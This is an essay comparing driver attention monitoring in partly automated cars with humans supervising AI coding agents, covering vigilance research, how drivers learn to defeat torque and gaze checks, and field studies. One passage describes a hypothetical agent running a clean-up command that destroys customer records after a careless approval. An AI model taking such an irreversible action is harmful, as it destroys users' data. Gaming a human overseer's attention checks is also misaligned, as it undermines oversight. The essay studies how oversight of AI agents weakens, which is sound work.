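# Driver attention monitoring in partly automated cars as a model for supervising AI agents

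## Why a person who supervises a machine stops paying attention

Many new cars can stay in a motorway lane and keep a set distance from the car in front, but not reliably enough to do so without supervision. The driver still has to watch the road and take over immediately if something goes wrong. Carmakers therefore fit driver monitoring systems, which use sensors and software to assess whether the driver is paying attention and give a warning if not. Some detect the small turning forces that the driver's hands put on the steering wheel, while others track the driver's eyes with a camera.

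Programmers now have a role similar to the driver's. They hand tasks to AI systems that run commands, change files and send messages, and they have to catch the mistakes. In both cases, the machine does the work properly almost all the time while a person watches for the rare error. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people are bad at this.

### Level 2 and its neighbours

Automated driving is usually described using the six levels in *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International. They run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), and Levels 1 to 3 matter here. At Level 1, a feature handles either steering or speed, such as adaptive cruise control, which keeps a chosen speed and following distance. At Level 2, partial driving automation, the system handles both together,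 as Volvo's Pilot Assist does by adding lane centring to cruise control. According to a chart from SAE International (2022), the driver of a Level 2 car "must constantly supervise" and must steer, brake or accelerate as needed to stay safe. At Level 3, the car drives itself under limited conditions, and the person has to drive only when the feature requests it, termed a "request to intervene" in an older SAE International summary.

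At Level 3, the job of noticing trouble moves from the driver to the system, which must detect when it cannot continue and alert the driver. A Level 2 system is not required to do this. It may steer towards a barrier without warning because the software has not registered a fault. A Level 2 driver does less steering and pedal work than a Level 1 driver but must watch the road just as closely.

These levels describe what a driver is supposed to do, so we cannot tell from a car's "Level 2" label whether its driver is doing it. SAE International gives the example of a driver who stops monitoring the road while using adaptive cruise control. That person still has the role of driver but is neglecting it.

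### Software agents and three ways to supervise them

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, most at Microsoft. They defined a software agent as a system that "autonomously plans and acts to accomplish user goals" by using tools and interacting with its environment. This excludes AI that only completes lines of code as a programmer types. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, fits the definition because it chooses its own steps. When told to fix a bug, it may search a project, edit several files, run the tests and install a missing package.

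People supervise such agents in three main ways. They can approve each action, in which case the agent displays an approval prompt and waits for the user to answer. They can watch the run by following the log of commands or the agent's written reasoning, and interrupt if the agent goes wrong. Or they can review the result once the agent has finished, for instance by reading every line of code it changed. Many also set limits beforehand, such as a list of commands the agent may never run. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a common compromise, in which the agent runs freely and stops for approval only when it meets a sign of risk, such as an irreversible operation or the use of sensitive data.

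The point at which a person reviews an agent's work limits which mistakes they can catch or prevent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that somebody who approves a general plan cannot catch a wrong detail in one of the commands that carry it out, and that a request that arrives after an irreversible action is only a notification. Review at the end shows everything the agent left behind, but it comes too late to stop an email that has already been sent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approving every step as impossible once agents carry out long chains of actions, and recommends human decisions at points chosen according to risk and reversibility.

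In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners about how they supervise agents. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works, 52.3% check the result at the end, and 40.2% let it run with little active monitoring (respondents could pick several answers). But the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed a year earlier rarely watched their agents work, and noticed trouble from crude cues such as a run that took oddly long. The two findings may not conflict, since stepping in when something looks wrong is much less work than watching throughout. Both studies rely on self-reports, which is a real weakness in research on attention.

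Watching an AI agent work is the form of supervision most like driving a Level 2 car. The person sees mostly correct behaviour and may get no signal when it goes wrong. Approving an agent's actions is less like driving, because the agent waits until the person responds. Even so, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which classifies agents by the user's role as SAE International classifies cars, lists disengagement and "meaningless approvals" as an open problem for users who act as approvers.

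### The clock test

During the Second World War, British aircrew searched the Bay of Biscay by radar for German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, yet the longer they sat at the screen, the more submarines they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. To imitate the radar screen, Mackworth built a clock-like device whose pointer moved in single steps and occasionally made a double step. People watched it for two hours and reported the double steps. Their accuracy fell by about 10% within the first half hour, then kept falling more slowly. Mackworth published the result in 1948 as *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search*. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) revisits that paper.

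People get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch for them, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Many experiments have replicated it. In most of them, performance stops falling after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the drop comes in the first 15.

A loss of 10% is not a collapse, and it is worth asking what exactly gets lost. Signal detection theory separates two reasons for a miss: the observer could not tell the signal from the background, or suspected a signal and held back from reporting it. Let *H* be the share of signals that the observer reports, *F* the share of non-signals that the observer wrongly reports, and *z* the function that turns a share into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity is then

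*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*).

Suppose an observer begins a watch with 80% hits and 5% false alarms and ends it with 70% hits and 2.5% false alarms. The hit rate has dropped, but *d′* is about 2.5 at both times. The observer can still distinguish signals from non-signals as well as before and has become less willing to report a signal.

The National Academies chapter reports that many vigilance experiments show that pattern, perhaps because people learn during the session how rare the signals are. In theory, this is reasonable. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best policy is to report a signal only when the evidence favours one by more than (1 − *p*)/*p* to one, where *p* is the share of events that are signals. That threshold is 99 to one when one event in a hundred is a signal, and 999 to one when one in a thousand is. On a road, a miss is far worse than a needless touch of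 the brake, so the threshold should be much lower. But it still rises as failures become rarer, so the supervisor of a more reliable machine will want stronger evidence before believing that it has failed.

Observers do lose sensitivity, mostly in demanding tasks where signals are hard to tell from background, events come quickly or the observer must hold things in memory. Watching an agent's scrolling log seems closer to these tasks than watching an empty motorway, though the experiments tested neither. The laboratory results are also mixed. When one researcher had people watch three displays at once, the decline began with the first signal, but another group used between 6 and 36 sources and found almost no decline over several hours, although people still missed signals.

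In partly automated cars, attention may decline in less than half an hour. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) reviews research on drivers whose vigilance declines because they have so little to do. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, a study that measured brain responses, distinguishes the effect of low demand, which can start early in a drive, from fatigue, which builds up over time at any level of automation. According to the study, inattention also can't be detected from how a Level 2 car moves, because the automation smooths out the weaving and changes in speed that would reveal a distracted driver in an ordinary car.

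### Bainbridge's ironies

Mackworth's observers only had to report what they saw. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, asked what happens when the watcher must also take over, mainly in plants such as chemical works. She argued that designers regard the human operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. This leaves the operator to watch the automatic system and step in when it fails.

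Bainbridge cited Mackworth and concluded that nobody can keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a source on which very little happens, which is a stronger claim than Mackworth's figures support. Her second point doesn't depend on vigilance research. The plant's owners installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, so the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them. At best, the operator can judge whether they look broadly acceptable.

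Taking over is harder still. An operator in manual control keeps a mental picture of the current state of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form it. Someone who has only been monitoring lacks that picture when the automation fails. Their manual skill has also faded from disuse, and the failure is likely to require more skill than usual. Bainbridge thought only a reliable automatic response would work for faults that develop within seconds. Hazards on a motorway can develop as fast, though a driver who has been watching the road will often have had some warning.

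Bainbridge also considered two remedies that reappear in different forms in modern cars and agents. One is to give the operator more events to catch. In laboratory studies, people detect more when signals come more often, but she warned against producing extra computer failures for this purpose, because the operator would stop trusting the system. The other, already a classic in control rooms, is to make the operator write down instrument readings at intervals. This log is an early periodic attention check, a test of the supervisor's presence triggered by elapsed time. Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers "without noticing what they are", so they can pass the check without taking in the readings.

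Her paper is an argument based on other people's studies, and it concerns operators with too little to do. Supervisors of AI can have too much to do. Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, distinguishes between losing vigilance through lack of stimulation and becoming exhausted by checking large amounts of output that one did not produce. The remedies conflict, because an extra prompt might rouse a bored supervisor but adds to the load of a tired one. Hallsworth suspects, but has no measurements to show, that a language model's fluent and carefully hedged explanations make matters worse by giving the impression that the system is already checking itself.

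### Habits that form over weeks

The vigilance decrement sets in within a session, and Mackworth found that breaks and shorter watches reduced it. Behavioural adaptation develops more slowly. It occurs when users change their behaviour in response to a safety measure, and the change may offset the measure's benefit. A driver who finds that the car holds its lane well on Monday and Tuesday may pick up a phone on Wednesday, even when well rested.

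The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, observed this in a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab. Ten volunteers drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist for a month. By the end, according to the corrected figures in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), they were more than 3 times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. The study covered only ten people in one model of car, so these multiples may not be typical of drivers in general. Rest would not reverse this kind of change, because the drivers had learned something about the car. Attention reminders are also safety measures, so users can adapt to them too, by learning what it takes to silence them.

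### Presence, gaze, comprehension and readiness

"Paying attention" can refer to four things that do not always occur together. Presence means the person is where they could act, in the driver's seat or at the keyboard. Gaze means their eyes are on the road or the prompt. Comprehension means they know what the machine is doing and can tell whether it is right. Readiness to act means they have the skill and the means to step in correctly in the time available.

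A driver might be travelling at 110 kilometres an hour in a Level 2 car, with one hand on the wheel and her eyes on the road, when the car in front changes lane and reveals a stationary lorry. She sees the lorry, but her car has braked correctly all morning, so she assumes it will brake this time too. Her foot is nowhere near the pedal, and the car is covering 30 metres every second. A wheel sensor and an eye camera would both have recorded her as attentive, even though she did not recognise that she might have to brake and was not ready to do so.

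A developer's agent might ask to run a clean-up command containing a pattern that also matches a folder of customer records. The developer reads the command and approves it without realising this, and he cannot restore the folder because nobody has copied it. In a milder case, one of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed approved an action expecting one thing and saw the agent do another. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large test of comprehension, in which only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a plainly dangerous command. However, the test did not track anyone's eyes, and the company was defending its own product.

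A machine cannot measure attention directly, so it measures proxies such as wheel torque, gaze or a click on a prompt. Carmakers who rely on these proxies assume that drivers who are made to stay present and watch the road will mostly also understand what is happening and be ready to act. Tesla relied on this assumption in 2023, when it recalled cars to strengthen the attention checks in Autopilot, its Level 2 system. Bainbridge's example of operators and their logbooks gives a reason to doubt the assumption, but an anecdote from a control room cannot establish whether it holds in cars. Can a machine keep its supervisor attentive by checking on them? If it can in a car, where the supervisor has a road to look at and seconds to respond, can it also do so for someone supervising an agent?

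## How cars check whether the driver is attending

Carmakers look for signs of attention at the steering wheel and in the driver's face. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, calls it direct monitoring when a sensor observes the driver and indirect monitoring when the system relies on the car's controls, such as steering input. Both produce a proxy for attention, which software uses to decide whether to warn the driver. That software can matter more than the sensors. In one well-documented Ford, the camera tracks gaze fairly well, yet a driver can look away almost all the time without triggering a warning.

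### Torque and touch

Torque sensing relies on a part that cars with electric power steering have anyway, a sensor that measures how hard the driver twists the wheel. When it registers small twists that neither the motor nor the road explains, the software infers that a hand is on the wheel. If a hand pushes on the rim with force *F*, at distance *r* from the centre, the torque is

*τ* = *F* *r* sin *θ*,

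where *θ* is the angle between the push and the line from the centre of the wheel to the hand. Suppose a hand hangs at three o'clock and pulls down with 5 newtons, roughly the weight of half a kilogram, on a rim 19 centimetres from the centre. It produces about 0.95 newton metres. At twelve o'clock the same hand presses straight towards the centre, and the torque is zero. Two hands of equal weight at nine and three o'clock cancel each other out. A driver can therefore hold the wheel just as an instructor would want and still get an attention reminder.

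The sensor can also wrongly indicate that a driver is attending, because it registers a twist of the steering wheel whatever the cause. The twist can come from a knee, or from a hand hanging from the rim while the driver reads a phone. Since a tug on the wheel ends the reminder, someone who has driven the car for a month may tug without looking up, much as Bainbridge's operators filled in their logs. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, has long objected to this method. It urged six carmakers that relied on steering torque alone to find a more effective check, according to its *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

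Capacitive sensing removes some of the false alarms. A hand on the steering wheel's rim changes how much electric charge a conducting layer under the cover holds, and the software infers contact from that change. The driver doesn't have to twist the wheel, so a light or balanced grip counts. A thick glove can weaken the signal enough to trigger a warning for an attentive driver who is already holding the wheel, and another conducting object on the rim can register as a hand. Even a perfect touch sensor would detect only that a hand is on the wheel, and a driver can hold the wheel while watching a film.

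### Cameras that follow the head and eyes

A monitoring camera usually works in infrared light, which lets the car illuminate the driver's face at night without dazzling them. Software finds the face in each image, estimates which way the head and eyes point, and traces that direction to a part of the cabin. In the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E that the NTSB examined after two fatal crashes, the camera sits on top of the steering column. Ford divides the driver's surroundings into zones, including the windscreen, the infotainment screen, the instrument cluster, the front side windows and the footwells, and counts the driver as attentive only when they are looking at the windscreen.

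Some ways of looking away are harder to detect than others. Euro NCAP's *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) distinguishes "owl" movements, in which the head turns and the eyes follow, from "lizard" movements, in which the eyes move while the face stays forward. A system that tracks only the head will miss a driver who faces the road but looks down at a phone in their lap. Euro NCAP's testers act out both kinds of movement, and also lean over as if to pick something up from the passenger's footwell.

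Camera systems have difficulty when something hides the driver's eyes. To earn points from Euro NCAP, a carmaker has to show that its system works from full daylight down to 1 lux (near darkness), for drivers aged 16 to 80 and all skin tones, with the eyelids open anywhere from 6 to 12 millimetres, and with a face mask on. Euro NCAP allows the system to stop working because of dark sunglasses, a hat, a fringe over the eyes or a hand at the top of the wheel, which can block a camera on the steering column, provided that the car informs the driver within ten seconds. Whether sunglasses count as dark depends on how much they block the light that the camera uses, so lenses that look black to a passenger may be transparent to the camera, and vice versa.

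A camera-based system can also measure the direction of a driver's gaze correctly and still wrongly conclude that he is watching the road. In one of the Ford crashes, the driver had probably been holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel. NTSB investigators had another person sit in the same posture in a similar car and look straight at a phone held there, first upright and then sideways. Both times, the software classified his gaze as "Front Windshield", although it did classify a look at the top of the dashboard, just below the glass, as off the road. The phone was in his line of sight to the road, and the camera, which faces the driver, could not capture what was between his eyes and the road. Euro NCAP now awards points for detecting phones in several raised positions, but its test leaves out a phone held up in the central part of the driver's view, where the problem is hardest.

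Detecting drowsiness requires different measurements. Euro NCAP treats eyes closed for one to two seconds as a microsleep and for three seconds or more as sleep, and a camera can time both. The Mach-E's camera system is not designed to detect drowsiness. A separate Ford feature detects it from variations in steering, but that feature works only while the driver steers, so it does not help during partial automation.

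Rezaei and Azarmi (2025) argue in *Driver-Net* that eye tracking alone can miss whether a driver is ready to take over. They used three cameras in a driving simulator to record hands and posture as well, and their software classified drivers as "ready" or "not ready" with an accuracy of up to 95.8%. The work concerns Level 3 cars, and cameras face easier conditions in a simulator than in a real car at sunset. Hands and posture do bear on readiness to act, which gaze does not, but no camera in the car measures comprehension.

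### From a glance to a warning

Most attention checks follow the same procedure. A timer runs while the sensor finds no sign of attention, and when it reaches a threshold, the car issues a reminder. If the sign of attention returns for long enough, a reset rule sets the timer back to zero. Otherwise, the car gives stronger warnings and eventually slows down. Some cars add a lockout. For example, Tesla's Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, becomes unavailable for the rest of the drive if the driver repeatedly ignores its warnings.

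Ford's Level 2 system, BlueCruise, has a hands-free mode for mapped motorways, at up to 80 miles (129 kilometres) an hour, and a hands-required mode for other roads with suitable lane markings. The NTSB documented version 1.0, the one in both crashed cars. In that version, if the driver looks down at the instrument cluster for 5 seconds without a break, a visual warning appears there. After another 3 seconds, the car adds a chime. If the driver is looking anywhere else off the road, the visual warning and the chime come together at 5 seconds, because a silent warning in the instrument cluster would be easy to miss. If the driver still does not look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration. Finally it brakes, to 10 kilometres an hour if it can detect the lane lines and there is no car ahead, or to a complete stop if it cannot detect the lines.

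At 110 kilometres an hour, the car covers about 150 metres before the first warning and 245 metres before the chime that follows a silent warning. A driver can meet a hazard and hit it well within that distance, so the warnings come too late to protect against a single badly timed glance. They must be meant to keep the driver looking at the road in general.

In hands-required mode, BlueCruise monitors the driver's gaze and checks for torque on the steering wheel. After 15 seconds without steering input, it shows a visual alert, followed by stronger alerts. A driver can avoid these alerts by tugging the wheel every 14 seconds, without holding it in between.

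The check is periodic, and none of these times depends on how risky the road ahead is. One of the crashes happened in a work zone with narrowed lanes and a reduced speed limit, and the NTSB noted that BlueCruise did not lower its alert thresholds there.

### How a fifth of a second resets the timer

BlueCruise's gaze timer returns to zero whenever the camera registers a look at the road of at least 0.2 seconds. That is one sample at the rate at which the car's monitoring module records gaze. (According to Ford, the car demands a longer look after it has warned someone who was looking at a distant spot such as the floor, but this is unusual.)

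A driver could look at her phone for 4.8 seconds, glance at the road for 0.2 seconds and look down again. Each glance resets the timer to zero, so she could repeat this for the whole drive without getting a warning, even though she would be looking away from the road 96% of the time.

More generally, if *T* is the threshold and *r* the shortest glance that resets the timer, a driver can avoid every warning while looking away for a share of the time just below

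*T* / (*T* + *r*).

Lowering *T* from 5 seconds to 3 usefully shortens the longest look away, but it cuts the share of time a driver can look away only from 96% to 94%. Raising *r* to 2 seconds while keeping *T* at 5 cuts that share to 71%.

Real drivers are less regular than this, but some come close. In the San Antonio crash, one of the two that the NTSB investigated, the driver glanced at the road three times in the last five seconds, for no more than 0.4 seconds each time, and the software classified him as attentive. Each of his glances at the infotainment screen was also shorter than the 2-second maximum that US design guidelines recommend for in-car devices. Checking each glance separately would have revealed little wrong with any of them.

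A car can instead add up the time the driver spends looking away. Euro NCAP's standard definition of repeated short distraction is looking away for a total of 10 seconds within any 30-second period. The driver with the phone has accumulated 4.8 seconds after her first look down and 9.6 after her second. She reaches the limit during her third look, 10.4 seconds after she first looked away, and the car warns her. The San Antonio driver would also have been over the limit, since the NTSB estimated that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. BlueCruise warned him twice in that period for longer looks away, but each time he soon went back to short ones.

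Adding up glances also has a reset problem. According to the NTSB, the October 2025 edition of Euro NCAP's rules required a 2-second look at the road to reset the clock. If the car clears its whole tally after that look, a driver can look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2, look away for another 4.8 and then watch the road for 2. She gets no warning, despite looking away for 9.6 of those 11.8 seconds. If the car instead counts each glance away until it is more than 30 seconds old, she has to look away less than a third of the time to avoid a warning.

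| Rule | A pattern that draws no warning | Time looking away |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds at once, reset by 0.2 seconds | 4.8 away, 0.2 forward | 96% |
| 3 seconds at once, reset by 0.2 seconds | 2.8 away, 0.2 forward | 93% |
| 5 seconds at once, reset by 2 seconds | 4.8 away, 2 forward | 71% |
| 10 seconds in total, wiped by 2 seconds | 4.8 away, 0.2 forward, 4.8 away, 2 forward | 81% |
| 10 seconds in any 30, never wiped | 4.8 away, 10.2 forward | 32% |

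The strictest rule would warn many people who are driving well. For example, a driver preparing to change lanes in heavy traffic might make five one-second checks of the mirrors and side window, with half-second looks ahead in between. If her car warns after a total of 5 seconds looking away and resets the count only after 2 seconds looking forward, it would warn her 7 seconds after she began, for doing what she should. The software has the same trade-off between misses and false alarms that Mackworth's observers had, and only better information reduces both. Where the driver is looking is useful information, and Euro NCAP allows carmakers to treat looking at a mirror differently from looking at a phone.

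### Super Cruise and Tesla

General Motors has used a camera since it launched Super Cruise, its hands-free Level 2 system, in 2017. The infrared camera sits on the steering column, and the system works only on roads that the company has mapped in advance. A light bar in the upper rim of the steering wheel glows green while Super Cruise is steering and flashes green when the driver has looked away too long. If the driver does not respond, the bar flashes red and the car beeps or vibrates the seat. If the driver still does not respond, the car slows to a stop and turns on its hazard lights. The bar is close to the driver's view of the road, so a driver who looks at the warning is also looking nearly at the road.

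Tesla began with torque alone and allowed its system on many more roads. The NTSB, which has investigated several crashes involving Tesla's system, contrasts this with Ford's approach, which monitors the driver's eyes and uses software to restrict hands-free driving to approved roads instead of relying on drivers to do so. In 2021 Tesla began using a camera above the mirror as a second check in some cars. The camera became the main check in later versions of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more capable Level 2 system, which falls back on torque when the camera cannot detect the driver's eyes.

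A car that monitors gaze instead of steering torque no longer warns drivers who watch the road with relaxed hands, and it catches many who read a phone with a hand on the wheel. But it also no longer requires a hand on the wheel, and drivers can steer sooner if a hand is already there. In hands-free mode, BlueCruise requires torque only when the driver first switches the mode on. Neither driver in the Ford crashes was ready to steer. One was not touching the wheel, and the other seems to have been resting her forearms on it.

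### The European thresholds

The European Union has required a distraction warning in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) require the car to warn a driver who has looked down for 3.5 seconds at 50 kilometres an hour or more, or for 6 seconds at lower speeds down to 20. In difficult conditions that the carmaker has declared in advance, the car may take 1.5 seconds longer. Because the limit changes at 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels further before it must warn at 49 kilometres an hour (82 metres) than at 50 (49 metres).

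The clock runs only while the driver is "looking down", which means their gaze is more than 30 degrees below eye level, no more than 55 degrees to either side, and more than 10 degrees from the windscreen and windows. This covers a phone in the lap and most infotainment screens. It doesn't cover a long look through the side window or a conversation with someone in the back seat, though a carmaker may choose to include more.

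The European Commission is stricter about resets in principle than Ford was, because a brief flick of the eyes out of the area and back must not reset the clock. But the carmaker decides how brief, as long as the system ignores flicks of up to 50 milliseconds, so a car that reset after 0.2 seconds could comply. The official tests are also undemanding. Unless the carmaker chooses otherwise, the test driver wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no facial hair except eyebrows, whereas Euro NCAP's testers put on a randomly chosen obstruction for every test.

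These limits may not apply during partly automated driving. The annex allows a car to switch the warning off while a Level 2 system is running, if that system has "an appropriate driver monitoring system" of its own. The clause sets no time limits for that monitoring system. The NTSB nevertheless describes the EU requirement as covering partial automation. In March 2026, the United Nations' forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation based on the EU's, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks such rules, so the approach will probably spread.

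UN Regulation 171, the international rule for Level 2 systems, requires them to monitor the driver and escalate their warnings. The Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) under this rule in April 2026. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that the authority sealed its safety review at Tesla's request and that an EU-wide vote was due in October. Outsiders therefore cannot check how the authority judged Tesla's attention monitoring, which leaves other countries with a poor basis for their vote.

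Euro NCAP's thresholds are tighter but voluntary. A carmaker that misses them loses points but can still sell the car. A single look away counts as a long distraction after 3 to 4 seconds. For repeated glances, a carmaker may propose an alternative to the 10-in-30 rule. Under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), the carmaker declares the total time its system lets a driver look away and how long a look at the road resets the count. The laboratory then tests the car against those figures, with a 2-second margin on the total, so two cars with the same points may treat the same driver differently. Testers also drive each car on public roads and note irrelevant warnings, and Euro NCAP can withhold points from a feature that drivers would find unacceptable.

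If the driver ignores a warning for 3 seconds, Euro NCAP allows the car to treat them as unresponsive. The car then gives a distinct warning and, within 5 seconds, must begin an emergency manoeuvre that stops it or slows it to below 10 kilometres an hour. The manoeuvre should therefore begin within about 12 seconds of the driver first looking down. To check this, a tester looks at their lap for at least 14 seconds.

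Euro NCAP publishes a separate grade for Level 2 systems. Its *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) gives 20 points for detecting distraction and 5 for checking the hands, a fair indication of how far opinion has moved away from torque. Testers score the assistance and the car's efforts to keep the driver engaged, each out of 100, and the grade is the lower of the two scores. A car with 90 for assistance and 60 for engagement gets 60, so its maker gains nothing by improving the steering until it has improved the supervision. This seems to me the most sensible idea in the European rules, because drivers relax as a system gets better.

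Euro NCAP also no longer awards points only for warnings. It rewards cars that make their collision warning or emergency braking more sensitive within one second of the driver looking away, so that it acts at least 0.2 seconds earlier than it would for an attentive driver. A car travelling at 110 kilometres an hour covers about 6 metres in that time. For glances at mirrors and instruments, this adjustment earns four fifths of the points, a similar adjustment to the lane-keeping system earns the rest, and a warning earns none. A carmaker that offers both warnings and adjustments may let the driver silence distraction warnings for the rest of the journey by acknowledging the first one. Earlier braking requires no action from the driver and produces no alert that they might learn to silence, but it helps only with hazards that the car's sensors detect. In both Ford crashes, the emergency braking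 was switched on but never activated.

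## Month-long observation of drivers in instrumented cars

To learn how drivers respond to a car's attention warnings after a few weeks of use, researchers lend volunteers a car fitted with cameras and record their ordinary trips. The video shows where the driver's hands and eyes were when each warning came on. Much of this work comes from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab, whose researchers found that drivers soon learn to deal with warnings before they escalate. Over the same weeks, the drivers became less attentive in the seconds around each warning.

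### Fourteen newcomers to Autopilot

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each had a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, after half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour on the road. To check attention, Autopilot relied on torque at the steering wheel and also accepted the use of certain controls, such as the wheel's scroll buttons. The car had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not yet use it for this purpose.

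Autopilot's first attention reminder was silent. A small grey icon of two hands on a wheel appeared on the central touchscreen, with a line of text and a flashing blue light, for up to about 15 seconds. If the driver did not respond, the icon turned red and the car sounded one tone, then two. Finally it sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The car occasionally skipped the middle stages.

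The volunteers drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. They responded to 98% of the warnings during the silent stage, after three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel. Another 72 warnings escalated. Sixteen of those ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver.

In about half of the first-stage reminders, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but was not twisting it enough for the sensor to register. More surprisingly, this was also true in eight of the nine lockouts in which the video showed the driver's hands. The researchers counted any touch, even a resting hand, as a hand on the wheel. The drivers in those eight lockouts may have been absorbed in something else, or may have thought the car was wrong to warn them. The video rarely shows which, because darkness, sunglasses and similar problems hid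 the driver's eyes in 11 of the 16 lockouts.

The pattern changed considerably over the month:

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that stopped at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalations per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Warnings that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
| Time to put a hand back on the wheel | 2.8 seconds | 2.8 seconds |

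First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, and escalations per 1,000 miles fell by 64%. The second figure is based on only 38 escalations in one group and 9 in the other, so the true fall could plausibly be between 23% and 83%.

The researchers coded the video from ten seconds before each warning to ten seconds after it. Around first-stage reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1. The shares of time spent looking down or over the shoulder and on activities unrelated to driving, such as handling a phone or eating, each rose by 9 points. Drivers who let go of the wheel after a reminder did so about a second sooner in week 4 than in week 1.

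### Why the alert log looks like good news

An engineer at a carmaker who had only the alert log would see that escalations had fallen by almost two thirds, lockouts had nearly disappeared, and drivers cleared most reminders within a few seconds. She could reasonably conclude that the warnings had taught drivers to pay attention. The increase in first-stage reminders might make her doubt this, but she could attribute it to a relaxed grip, because many reminders go to drivers who are holding the wheel too lightly.

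The video suggests a different explanation. Applying the table's percentages to the reminder rates, we estimate that reminders to drivers with no hands on the wheel rose from about 52 to 189 per 1,000 miles, while reminders to drivers already touching the wheel fell from about 210 to 142. The estimate is rough because the coders could not always see the driver's hands. But it shows how a 26% rise in logged reminders could hide a more than threefold rise in the kind that should worry the engineer.

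An escalation means only that the sensor did not detect the required response from the driver in time. An engineer who counts escalations cannot distinguish a driver who watches the road throughout from one who keeps reading her phone and nudges the wheel at each reminder, because neither will ever cause one.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned the timing of the sequence and found windows in which they could do other things. This is plausible, and they cite earlier research in which people developed a sense of when a reminder was due, but their own data are not direct evidence of it. The researchers examined only the periods around warnings, so a driver who had learned the interval exactly and nudged the wheel just before each reminder would not appear in the data. The rise in reminders suggests that many drivers instead used the icon as their cue to nudge the wheel. They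 had no strong reason to act sooner, since the first stage made no sound and carried no penalty.

Part of the fall in escalations may also have a more innocent explanation. In the first week, drivers were new to both the car and Autopilot, and many of their escalations began with a hand already on the wheel, so some drivers may simply have been learning what the car required. That would fit the finding that first-stage reminders ended about 0.4 seconds sooner by week 4, although drivers whose hands were off the wheel took as long as before to put one back.

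This kind of learning also complicates the evidence on inattention. If drivers who held the wheel learned to satisfy the sensor, they would trigger fewer warnings, and a larger share of the remaining warnings would go to drivers with their hands off the wheel. Disengagement around warnings would then increase even if nobody became less attentive over the whole trip. This shift probably isn't the full explanation, since reminders to drivers without hands on the wheel seem to have become much more frequent per mile. But Mueller and colleagues did not code whole trips, so we do not know how much attention fell in the periods between warnings.

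The reminders briefly drew drivers' eyes away from the road. On average, drivers looked at the road, mirrors or windows for 77% of the time before a first-stage reminder but only 56% during it, because they looked at the touchscreen, the only display in the car. The figure went back up to 74% afterwards. Drivers nudged the wheel in response to the reminder, but the time they spent on activities unrelated to driving barely changed, from 26% before it to 23% after.

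Mueller and colleagues call the slowdown and lockout effective deterrents, because lockouts became rarer and the driver with 12 of them began to respond sooner. I don't think 16 lockouts, most of them from one person, can support that claim. That driver also had a month of practice, and the study had no comparison group without the lockout. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, and two of them once tried within two seconds, so they may not have understood what had happened.

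David Harkey, the president of IIHS, blamed what drivers learn from the car. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), he said that if people learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel, they will do exactly that. IIHS also acknowledged that the effect on safety is hard to judge. Short lapses are less dangerous than long ones, but if they come often enough, the moments of attention between them may be too brief to help much.

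### Volvo drivers and the 17-fold figure

The Volvo studies compared each group's driving with and without automation. The first, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021), studied the ten Volvo S90 drivers whose habits IIHS had reported in 2020. IIHS originally announced that, after a month, these drivers were over 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist as when driving manually. It changed the figure to 17 after the researchers found errors in the video coding.

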